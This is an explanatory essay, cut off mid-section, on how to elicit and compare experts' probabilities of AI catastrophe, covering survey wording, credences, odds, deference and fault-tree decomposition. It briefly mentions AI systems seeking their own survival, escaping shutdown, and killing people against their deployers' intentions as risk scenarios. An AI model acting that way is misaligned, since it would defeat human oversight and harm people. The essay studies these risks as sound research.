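# Eliciting and comparing expert disagreement about AI risk

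## What experts disagree about and why their numbers are hard to compare

Expert elicitation means asking experts for their judgement, often as a probability, on questions that measurement alone cannot answer. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), the question is usually how likely AI is to kill everyone, or to do harm on a comparable scale. The answers, known in the field as p(doom), short for "probability of doom", range from well below 1% to above 99%. It is often unclear which outcome each expert was giving a probability for, which makes it hard to tell how much they disagree.

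In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that the post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), backed Coxon and wrote that AI might wipe out humanity, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

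The claim changed as other people repeated it. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Hubinger thought current risks were low. It attached the 10% to a future without proper safeguards, a condition missing from the sentence quoted above. A week later, *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted the post correctly but then restated it as a chance of destruction "by 2030". The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) has the same date in its headline. Adding that date makes the claim much stronger. If the yearly risk were constant, 10% over ten years would mean about 4% by the end of 2030, and less if most of the danger lies in systems that nobody has built yet.

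Critics had a more basic complaint, that the number was not based on anything. Shendruk called it "a hunch with a percent sign". Gold (2026) pointed out in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold worries that the public hears "10%" from a senior researcher and assumes that data or a model produced it. Some people who give such numbers would concede most of this. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of neural networks, put the risk at 10–20% in August 2026 and said in the same interview that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (Scribner 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

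So the two sides are closer than they sound about what the number describes, which is a person's state of belief. Whether it is worth stating is a separate question. The critics advise warning people in words instead, but words can be vague. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, spoke that same week of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (quoted in Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). A reader cannot tell whether he had 2% or 40% in mind. Gold also grants that probabilities of this kind can be useful for comparing beliefs and for updating them on new information.

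### The published figures

Experts' figures can be compared only when they are answers to the same question, and most are not. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave one of the higher recent estimates, "about a 50% chance we all die", in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), but disclaimed any precision. The writer Andrew Doyle gives a period of thirty years for Hinton's 10–20%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the wording behind a figure from Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the question that a large 2023 survey put to AI researchers.

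Groups of forecasters have used tighter definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a standing panel of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute brought together 22 people who were either concerned or sceptical about AI. The newest forecasters are AI systems, and Harford (2026) describes their estimates in *The problem with P(doom)*.

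| Who and when | Figure | Outcome | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | Axios |
| Geoffrey Irving, October 2026 | about 50% | everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | no date for the deaths | Irving |
| Geoffrey Hinton, after leaving Google in 2023 | 10–20% | human extinction | thirty years | Doyle |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |
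| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | 20% | "it turns out catastrophic" | none given | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity | none given | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 (median) | 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | by 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
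| AI forecasting systems, 2026 | under 5% | AI kills roughly a billion people | by 2050 | Harford |
| Concerned group; sceptical group | 20%; 0.12% | existential catastrophe caused by AI | by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |

The outcomes experts are estimating differ at least as much as their percentages. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, took the phrase in the title from another researcher's warning and asked which outcomes are supposed to be similarly bad to extinction. The 272 experts in *Prioritizing risks from AI* saw a more than 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes within five years from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, but a financial loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. That 10% isn't directly comparable to Hubinger's, which is for human extinction.

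The same experts can give very different probabilities depending on how a question defines an AI disaster. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The panel's median was at most 5% for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year.

Wording does not explain all of the differences, though. The concerned and sceptical groups in the last row answered the same question with the same deadline, and their answers differ by a factor of more than 150.

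### Credence, conditional credence, odds and crux

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a statement, given as a probability between 0 and 1. The statement must be precise enough to be true or false. "AI kills all humans before 2037" is precise enough, but "AI turns out catastrophic" is not yet. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in the first statement thinks it is as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten balls.

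A conditional credence is a credence in one statement on the supposition that another is true. Some of the most pessimistic published views take this form. *The Problem* (2024) states the view of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe. A person could have a credence of 0.9 in that conditional but only 0.2 in such AI arriving this decade, which gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for a catastrophe by that route. Another person could reach 0.18 from a conditional credence of 0.3 and a credence of 0.6 in the arrival, and the two would seem to agree if each were asked only for the final number.

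If a catastrophe could happen under either scenario, a person has to weight its probability in each by the likelihood of that scenario, then add the results. For example, someone might share the LEAP medians for 2050, which are 0.05 under rapid progress and 0.01 under slow progress, and give rapid progress a probability of 0.3 and slow progress 0.7, with nothing in between. Their overall credence in a catastrophe would be 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.022.

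Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a credence of 0.2 is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. Near 0 and 1, odds show differences that look trivial as percentages. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's p(doom) is 99% in Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 99.9% in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) and 99.99% in Scribner's article. These figures are within one percentage point of each other, but as odds they are 99, 999 and 9,999 to 1. To come down to even odds, someone at 99.99% would need contrary evidence about a hundred times as strong as someone at 99% would need.

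A crux is a statement that would change a person's credence in the main question if they learned whether it was true. One possible crux is the claim that people will always be able to switch off an AI that behaves badly. Suppose someone gives this claim a probability of 0.8, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.05 if it is true and at 0.3 if it is false. Their overall estimate of the risk is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.1, and learning whether the claim is true would either halve or triple it. The claim is not a crux for someone who would say 0.1 either way, even if the two people argue about it.

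### Why two people give different numbers

Two people may give different numbers because they are thinking of different events, have different evidence, reason differently from the same evidence, or defer to others to different degrees.

The easiest of these to overlook is that the estimates may be about different events. Every extinction is also a case of things going really badly, so a consistent person must give the broader outcome at least as high a probability as the narrower one. Amodei's 25% could therefore be higher than Hubinger's figure even if the two men agreed about everything. Asking them both about the same statement would show whether they disagree.

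Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AIs with very different final goals would still seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least worried participants were also the least familiar with ideas like this one. Field concludes that better explanation of the concepts should come first, but the lack of worry could instead explain the unfamiliarity, since a person who finds the whole worry far-fetched has little reason to read about it. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers. The available evidence also changes over time, so a credence from 2023 and one from late 2026 are based on very different AI systems, even when they come from the same person.

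Experts who have read the same material can still disagree about what it implies, and more reading is unlikely to resolve that kind of disagreement. Shendruk reasons from precedent and, because there is none, finds no basis for a calculation. Irving reasons from mechanism, asking which capabilities an AI would need to kill everyone, and thinks four types would be enough. In the LEAP panel, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would ever reach a tenth of the world's population, with some expecting smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

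Deference is harder to see from outside. A person's independent impression is what they would believe from their own reasoning, before allowing for what others believe, and their all-things-considered credence is what they believe after allowing for it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had long worried more about climate change than about AI, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed and that he had thought much less about AI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, October 2026), he explained that he had joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be.

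Suppose two people each have an independent impression of 0.02, and both know a colleague who says 0.3. If one moves halfway towards the colleague's number and the other ignores it, they report 0.16 and 0.02. Their answers differ by a factor of eight, though they weighed the arguments identically. Deference also makes a group appear to contain more independent opinions than it does. If ten people have all shifted towards one famous scientist, an average of their numbers counts that scientist's opinion many times.

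### Who counts as an expert

Most of the credences collected come from machine-learning researchers, AI safety researchers and practised forecasters. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but Field's evidence suggests that many do not know the arguments about risk. Safety researchers know these arguments, but people who think the danger is small seldom choose that career, so safety researchers' average estimate is bound to be high. Self-selection can be strong. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median answer to a slightly altered version of the 2023 survey question was around 50%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed.

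The best-known practised forecasters are the "superforecasters", who earned the name by making unusually accurate predictions in tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) notes that they have remained accurate over several years, but on geopolitical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute described their record as one over short time horizons when it announced its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*).

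That tournament allows a direct comparison because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant subject were about equally accurate, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and individually neither did better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and subject experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. The experts were more accurate across four such measures of AI progress, which is some evidence in their favor, but four closely related questions are a weak basis for trusting their forecasts for 2100. Accuracy on the short-run questions was also not associated with any particular view of the long-run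 risks.

No one has a track record of forecasting human extinction, and waiting will not produce much of one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasts testable by tying them to something measurable and setting a deadline, but Harford calls this "not wholly satisfactory" for the death of all humans. No one would be left to score the forecasts if extinction happened, and survival would reveal little about who forecast better, because nearly everybody predicted it. Ten years without extinction would favour someone who had given it a 0.1% chance over someone who had said 10% by a factor of only 0.999/0.9, or 1.11. Smaller disasters are easier to learn from because people can observe them, and Harford thinks they might tell us something about the larger risks, though experts could disagree about how much.

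An assessor, the person who collects, compares or combines the experts' credences, must therefore start by wording the question so that everyone is judging the same event. The assessor then splits the risk into statements that people can judge one at a time, chooses the experts and collects their credences. The next steps are to measure the disagreement, trace it to particular statements, and look for future events that would reduce it. All of this should come before the assessor considers whether to combine the numbers, how much weight to give each expert, and how far the assessor's own opinion may decide whom to believe. A 2017 model of the disagreement between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel is small enough to take through several of these steps by hand.

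## Wording the question and fixing what the probability means

"What's your p(doom)?" doesn't specify what counts as doom, how soon it has to happen, what role AI has to play in it, or what to assume about the precautions people take in the meantime. Unless the assessor specifies these, each expert will answer using their own unstated assumptions.

### From a vague question to a usable one

In the question "How likely is it that AI ends in catastrophe?", the clearest outcome to substitute for "catastrophe" would be extinction. But that excludes a future in which people survive and permanently lose control of what happens to them, which researchers call disempowerment. Because disempowerment is hard to recognise from outside, an assessor who wants to include it has to describe what an observer would see, for example that no government could any longer shut down the AI systems running its army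 and power grid.

Deaths are easier to count. The AI systems' forecasts that Harford reports come from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which covers losses from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. Asking about disasters of several sizes lets the assessor check the answers against each other, because a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity cannot be more probable than one that kills at least a thousand people. With the LEAP panel's threshold, the question becomes "How likely is it that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years?"

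The question gives the length of the disaster, five years, but no deadline for it. An expert who expects such a disaster in the 2200s should therefore count it, while a colleague thinking about the next decade will not. Adding "by the end of 2050" removes that ambiguity.

"Causes" is still ambiguous. Terrorists might use AI to design a virus, an automated warning system might mistake a flock of birds for missiles and start a nuclear war, or an AI system might kill people in pursuit of a goal that nobody gave it. Some experts would count all three, while others would count only the last. The assessor could ask about all deaths that would not have happened without AI, or only about deaths from AI systems acting against the intentions of the people who deployed them. Either question is usable, but the first should get a higher probability.

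The easiest detail to forget is whether the probability should account for future precautions. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 70% chance that governments will impose strict controls on AI, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% with the controls and 20% without them. This expert should answer 20% if asked for the risk assuming nobody adds any precautions, but about 7% if asked for the overall risk (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.074). Both answers are honest, but a reader who saw them without the questions would assume they came from two people who disagreed.

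Asking an expert to suppose that nobody adds precautions can unintentionally lower their estimate of the risk. Governments may tighten the rules only after a frightening accident, so the expert may take the absence of new rules as evidence that there were few accidents. The assessor can avoid this by asking the expert to imagine that the rules stay the same whatever accidents happen.

After these changes the question might read:

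> What is the probability that, by the end of 2050, AI systems acting against the intentions of the people who deployed them kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, allowing for the precautions you expect companies and governments to take?

A simple way to check a question's wording is to imagine a historian in 2051 with access to every record. If the historian would still have to ask what the question meant, the wording needs more work. This question might fail the check if a system's operators had contradictory intentions, and the assessor would have to decide whether such cases are common enough to matter.

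### How much the wording changes the answers

The best evidence on wording comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers. In October 2023 it emailed everyone it could reach who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the results in a 2024 preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and in a 2025 journal article with the same title. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but its October 2025 *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon".

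Each respondent was randomly assigned one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed in the cause they named and in whether they had a deadline. All respondents also received a separate question, in which they were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

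| Event in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

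The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. In the first row, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%. Someone can truthfully report either figure as the researchers' estimate of the risk, but should say which average it is.

The second row should not be higher than the first, because any extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is also caused by AI advances. Yet the group that received the narrower second question gave higher answers. The gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction. Naming a way the disaster could happen probably made it easier to imagine.

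The mean in the last row was much lower, although one would expect higher answers, since "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction and the question assumes that the machines behind most of the worry exist. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, some of them very good, which may have lowered their answers for the bad ones.

Still, the wording moved the averages by a few percentage points, far less than the disagreement among people who answered the same version. On the first question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 points. AI Impacts reasonably concludes that the median for something like extinction is at least 5% whichever version is used.

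Wording mattered more when Grace and colleagues asked about dates. Half of the respondents gave the probability that high-level machine intelligence would be feasible within a fixed number of years, and half gave the number of years until it reached a fixed probability. An even chance was 34 years away according to the first group and 17 according to the second. The combined forecast for an even chance was 2047 for machines able to do every task (high-level machine intelligence) and 2116 for machines able to do every occupation, though the two sound much alike. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the questions. For instance, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

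The Harvard event's much higher answers came from a modified version of the first question in the table. The organisers added the word "unimpeded", which is an assumption about precautions, and asked people to choose from ranges, whereas AI Impacts had let them type a number. They also surveyed a self-selected audience, more than two years after the AI Impacts survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists all of these as possible reasons for the difference, and the data can't separate their effects.

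### The complaint that the questions lead the witness

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He argued that if people are told to assume high-level machine intelligence will exist, almost any answer can support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and the survey did not ask them to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions were about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen.

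Grace replied in the same article that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that people had often claimed nobody in AI is worried, and that the survey answers disprove this even if the answers are poor forecasts. It also says that half the respondents had answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction.

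Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to the last row of the table and is a reason to quote that result as a conditional credence. The three direct questions about extinction do not contain the assumption. Van Erven's point is a difficulty for both sides, because the version that came closest to naming a mechanism got the highest answers. Dietterich seems to be right about careful analysis. A median of 5% shows that many researchers do not dismiss the danger, but we should not expect quick answers in a sixteen-minute survey to distinguish 5% from 2%.

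AI Impacts acknowledges that its questions combined extinction with disempowerment, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in comments that they had other outcomes in mind. News reports still described the result as a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

### Asking researchers what worries them most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London reject asking for probabilities altogether. They argue that it treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. In the summer of 2024 they surveyed researchers who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies. One question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into about fifty categories,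 assigning each answer to up to three.

Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse with 9.9%, misinformation with 8.8% and lost jobs with 7.1%. Existential risk came to 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the emphasis on long-term dangers in AI safety. However, the 3.4% depends on how they sorted the answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, and a different team might have put some of those answers under existential risk. Combined, the four categories account for 10.4%, or less if some answers were in more than one of them.

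The 3% and AI Impacts' 5% aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability. If a hundred researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and thought it nearly certain that AI would flood elections with false information, they might all name misinformation as their greatest worry. The share naming extinction in response to the open question would then be 0%, while the median answer to the probability question would be 5%. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at only 1% might also worry about it more than anything else because so much is at stake.

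In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. 86% of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. The same group of respondents gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similar outcome.

The UCL result is evidence against the idea that AI researchers as a profession are preoccupied with extinction. It also suggests that they differ partly because they disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across the board, is inevitable. Among researchers who thought it was, 5% gave a worry about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not.

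### Very small probabilities

Some experts have credences far below 1%, and a form that suggests whole percentages is useless to them. The sceptical group's median of 0.12% would round to zero, as would one chance in a billion, although the two estimates differ by a factor of more than a million.

The format may also affect people who give larger probabilities. The organisers of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, they first showed people examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X", which for small probabilities is almost the same as giving odds. Grace and colleagues note that the estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, enough to turn 2% into a few chances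 in a hundred million.

The organisers changed the answer format and introduced the examples at the same time. The new format may have let people express small numbers they already had in mind, or the lightning example may have lowered their answers. An assessor could find out by dividing people into four groups, one for each combination of format (percentages or "1 in X") and examples (shown or not shown). Until then, there is no good reason to treat the lower numbers as the true ones.

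An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, was surprised by the size of the effect but thought it was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had considered the subject before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. AI Impacts makes a similar case for its respondents, arguing that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1 rather than 5.

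The objection about rounding is fair, but it would also have applied to the graduates, whose answers collapsed anyway. More likely, many of them had no settled number to round. A better argument is that the AI researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median answer of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it, whereas practice with small probabilities should have lowered the answers. Even this is weak evidence, because people who are already worried tend to think about the subject more.

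A cautious assessor would ask for the same credence as a percentage and as a "1 in N" chance, and show the expert any mismatch. An expert who answers 1% and then 1 in 50,000 can say which is closer to what they believe, or that neither is close.

### What the number is a measure of

Even an expert who understands the event perfectly may mean different things by "10%". In most of this debate it is a degree of belief, as with Hinton's figure, which he admits is a guess. The outcome cannot show that a single degree of belief was wrong unless it was 0 or 1. But a person's degrees of belief can contradict each other, and someone who notices a contradiction has a reason to change at least one of them.

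Economists and statisticians often define a credence by the bets that a person would accept. Someone with a credence of 0.1 should pay up to 10p for a ticket that returns £1 if the event happens. Such bets give people a reason to be honest about elections, but nobody could collect winnings after extinction. The usual workaround is a loan. Suppose a sceptic with a credence of 0.001 in extinction within ten years lends £100 to someone with a credence of 0.1, who will repay it after ten years only if humanity survives. Ignoring ordinary interest, the sceptic needs £100.10 back to break even, and the borrower can offer up to £111.11. Both should accept any repayment in between. But £11 on £100 over ten years is about 1% a year, and the interest rates people accept vary by more than that for reasons unrelated to AI, so we could infer very little about either person's beliefs from the terms they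 agreed.

Others read a probability as a frequency, the share of similar cases in which the event happened, but it is hard to decide which cases are similar. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recalls that members of the Forecasting Research Institute's concerned group were impressed by precedents in which a more intelligent species had driven a less intelligent one to extinction, while the sceptics were impressed by how slowly sweeping changes usually come. Extinction is common in the first set of cases and absent from the second, so the frequency depends on a judgement about which cases to use.

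Finally, an expert may calculate the number from a model, which is a set of explicit assumptions. Models do not remove the disagreement either. Grace and colleagues compare several models of when AI will transform the economy or match human abilities in general, and the dates by which these models give a 50% chance range from 2052 to after 3000. The judgement-based forecasts they also list ranged from 2039 to 2060 when a 2023 review collected them. A model's output is also conditional on the model being right. Suppose an expert publishes a model that gives a 20% risk, thinks the model has a 30% chance of being right, and would otherwise put the risk at 1%. Their overall estimate is then 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7%, about a third of the published figure.

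To compare experts, the assessor should ask each one for a degree of belief, since everyone has one or can form one, and ask separately whether it is based on a model, a set of precedents or a bet. The second answer will help the assessor investigate why two experts differ.

### Before or after listening to others

The question "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction?" does not specify whether to give an independent impression or an all-things-considered credence, so some respondents will have given one and some the other.

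Collecting only experts' all-things-considered credences can hide a disagreement. Suppose Ana's independent impression of the risk is 0.4 and Ben's is 0.02, and each gives the other's opinion a weight of 40%. Ana's all-things-considered credence is then 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.248, and Ben's is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.172. An assessor who sees only these numbers will conclude that the two roughly agree and may not look further, even though Ana's own reasoning leads to a risk twenty times as high as Ben's.

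Deference also distorts averages by counting one expert's opinion more than once, as with the famous scientist. Suppose a third expert, Chen, also has an independent impression of 0.02, and Ben now moves halfway towards Ana while Ana and Chen keep to their own opinions. The reported credences are then 0.4, 0.21 and 0.02, which average 0.21, while the independent impressions average about 0.147. The reported average is higher because Ana's opinion enters twice, once in her own answer and once in Ben's, so it makes up half of the average instead of a third. If the assessor then shifts towards Ana as well because she is famous, her opinion enters a third time.

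The remedy is to ask each expert for both an independent impression ("What would you believe if you had only your own reasoning to go on?") and an all-things-considered credence ("What do you believe, taking into account that others disagree?"). Independent impressions are the right ones for tracing a disagreement to its causes, and usually for averaging. Someone who can consult only one expert should ask for the all-things-considered credence, because it already takes into account what that expert knows about everyone else's views.

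People are not very good at reporting what they would have believed on their own, especially after years in a field where everyone knows everyone else's probability estimates. Asking experts before they talk to each other helps a little. Even sincere independent impressions may rest on shared evidence. Lohn gives the case of two experts who read the same articles and come to different conclusions. Each reasoned independently, but a mistake in the articles would mislead both.

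### Whether to ask for probabilities at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue, like Gold and Shendruk, that past cases cannot support an estimate, and they add that there is no theory from which to deduce one. They accept that earlier technologies and catastrophes offer qualitative lessons, but they hold that a policy that burdens people needs a justification others can examine.

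Harford doubts that the numbers help much even when they are right. He retells the story of a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even a perfect forecast could have misled them, because they needed to think about whether the power would go into mainframes or into laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the exact probability of an AI catastrophe would still not know what kind of catastrophe to prepare for. Harford also thinks people often make forecasts to get attention or make conversation.

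Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the more technical complaint that a single probability combines two kinds of uncertainty, randomness and ignorance. His example is the chance of rolling a star on a six-sided die when you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The roll is random, and you also don't know what is on the other three sides.

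You have seen three of the six sides, and one has a star. The evidence for a star is therefore 1/6, which Lohn calls the Belief in a star. The other two sides you have seen have none, so up to four sides could have one, and the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you guess that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance, and it would close if you saw the other three sides.

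For AI, Lohn suggests describing each expert's position with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and he calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which leaves out I. For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6, so the probability is 1/3, as above.

Experts can give the same probability while holding very different views. An expert at 0.25 might have C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance, or C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. The second expert has almost no evidence either way and regards a catastrophe as almost entirely plausible. Conversely, two people with very different probabilities might see the same evidence for catastrophe. Lohn imagines a sceptic with C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5, whose probability is 0.001, and a worried person with C = 0.0005, N =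 0.0015 and I = 0.998, whose probability is 0.25. They differ only in how strong they think the case against catastrophe is and how much they think is unknown. Nobody has asked real experts the extra questions, so we don't know whether any of them hold views like these.

The scheme is good at exposing that sort of difference, but it has problems. When ignorance is very high, a little more evidence can change the probability a lot. If the expert with C = 0.001 and N = 0.003 finds slightly more evidence and raises C to 0.003, the probability jumps from 0.25 to 0.5. The formula is also only one way to convert these values into a probability. Sharing the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give the die a probability of 5/12.

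Combining experts' judgments is harder still. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each person's view is ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the result depends on which of two standard rules the assessor uses for conflicting evidence. One rule gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32, and the other gives 0.042 for both. Lohn acknowledges that such strange and varied results are an important shortcoming, and that Belief and Plausibility are as hard to elicit accurately as probabilities. He recommends still asking for the probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against.

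The main reply to all of these critics is that people have to act, and their actions imply something about likelihood. AI Impacts makes this argument in defence of its survey: a government that decides to rush a technology or to regulate it is relying on a guess about the future, even if nobody writes the guess down. Suppose that delaying a new AI system by a year would do 1 unit of harm, a catastrophe would do 100, and the delay would halve the probability of a catastrophe, p. The delay is worthwhile if 0.5 × p × 100 is more than 1, that is, if p is above 0.02. A minister who accepts these figures and refuses the delay because they think its harm outweighs its benefit has acted as if p were below 0.02.

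The minister cannot decide what to do here from Belief and Plausibility alone. For the expert with almost complete ignorance, Belief is 0.001 and Plausibility is 0.997, and the threshold of 0.02 lies between them. The minister needs another rule, such as always preparing for whatever is plausible, but that rule would justify enormous spending on any danger that nobody understands.

This reply only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. It shows that a decision-maker has to judge likelihood, but not that an expert's number justifies imposing the decision on everyone else. How much that matters depends on what the precaution costs. If it cost 0.01 units instead of 1 and worked equally well, it would be worth taking at any probability above 0.0002. The sceptical group's median is six times that, so both the sceptics and the concerned group should favour the precaution, and the government would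 not have to decide whose number was right.

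## Splitting the risk into statements that can be judged one at a time

A well-worded question still produces only one number per expert. If one expert says 2% and another says 30%, neither can tell which part of the other's reasoning they reject. Decomposition means splitting a risk into several statements whose probabilities together give the probability of the whole. Each expert assigns a probability to every statement, so the assessor can see where they disagree. But a badly chosen set of statements can make the overall probability much too low or much too high.

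### Fault trees and conditional chains

The method comes from engineering. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of reactor accidents. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) calls it the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure.

A fault tree starts from the disaster, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. Gates connect each event to the ones below it. At an AND gate, all the events below have to happen, while at an OR gate one is enough. For example, a reactor core might melt if the cooling stops AND the operators react too late, and the cooling might stop if a pump breaks OR the power fails. An event tree works forwards from an event such as a burst pipe and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. Each path is a chain of events in which every step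 depends on the steps before it.

The method assumes that engineers, who can list a reactor's parts, can also identify most of the ways it could fail. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption fits AI poorly, because AI systems operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that are hard to notice. A tree for AI risk leaves out any cause of disaster that nobody has thought of.

To see how the probabilities combine, imagine 1,000 equally likely futures. Statement A is true in 400 of them, and B is true in 300 of those 400. Both are then true in 300 of the 1,000, and we can write that share as 400/1,000 × 300/400. In general,

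P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where the bar means "given that". To add a third statement, treat "A and B" as a single statement and apply the rule again:

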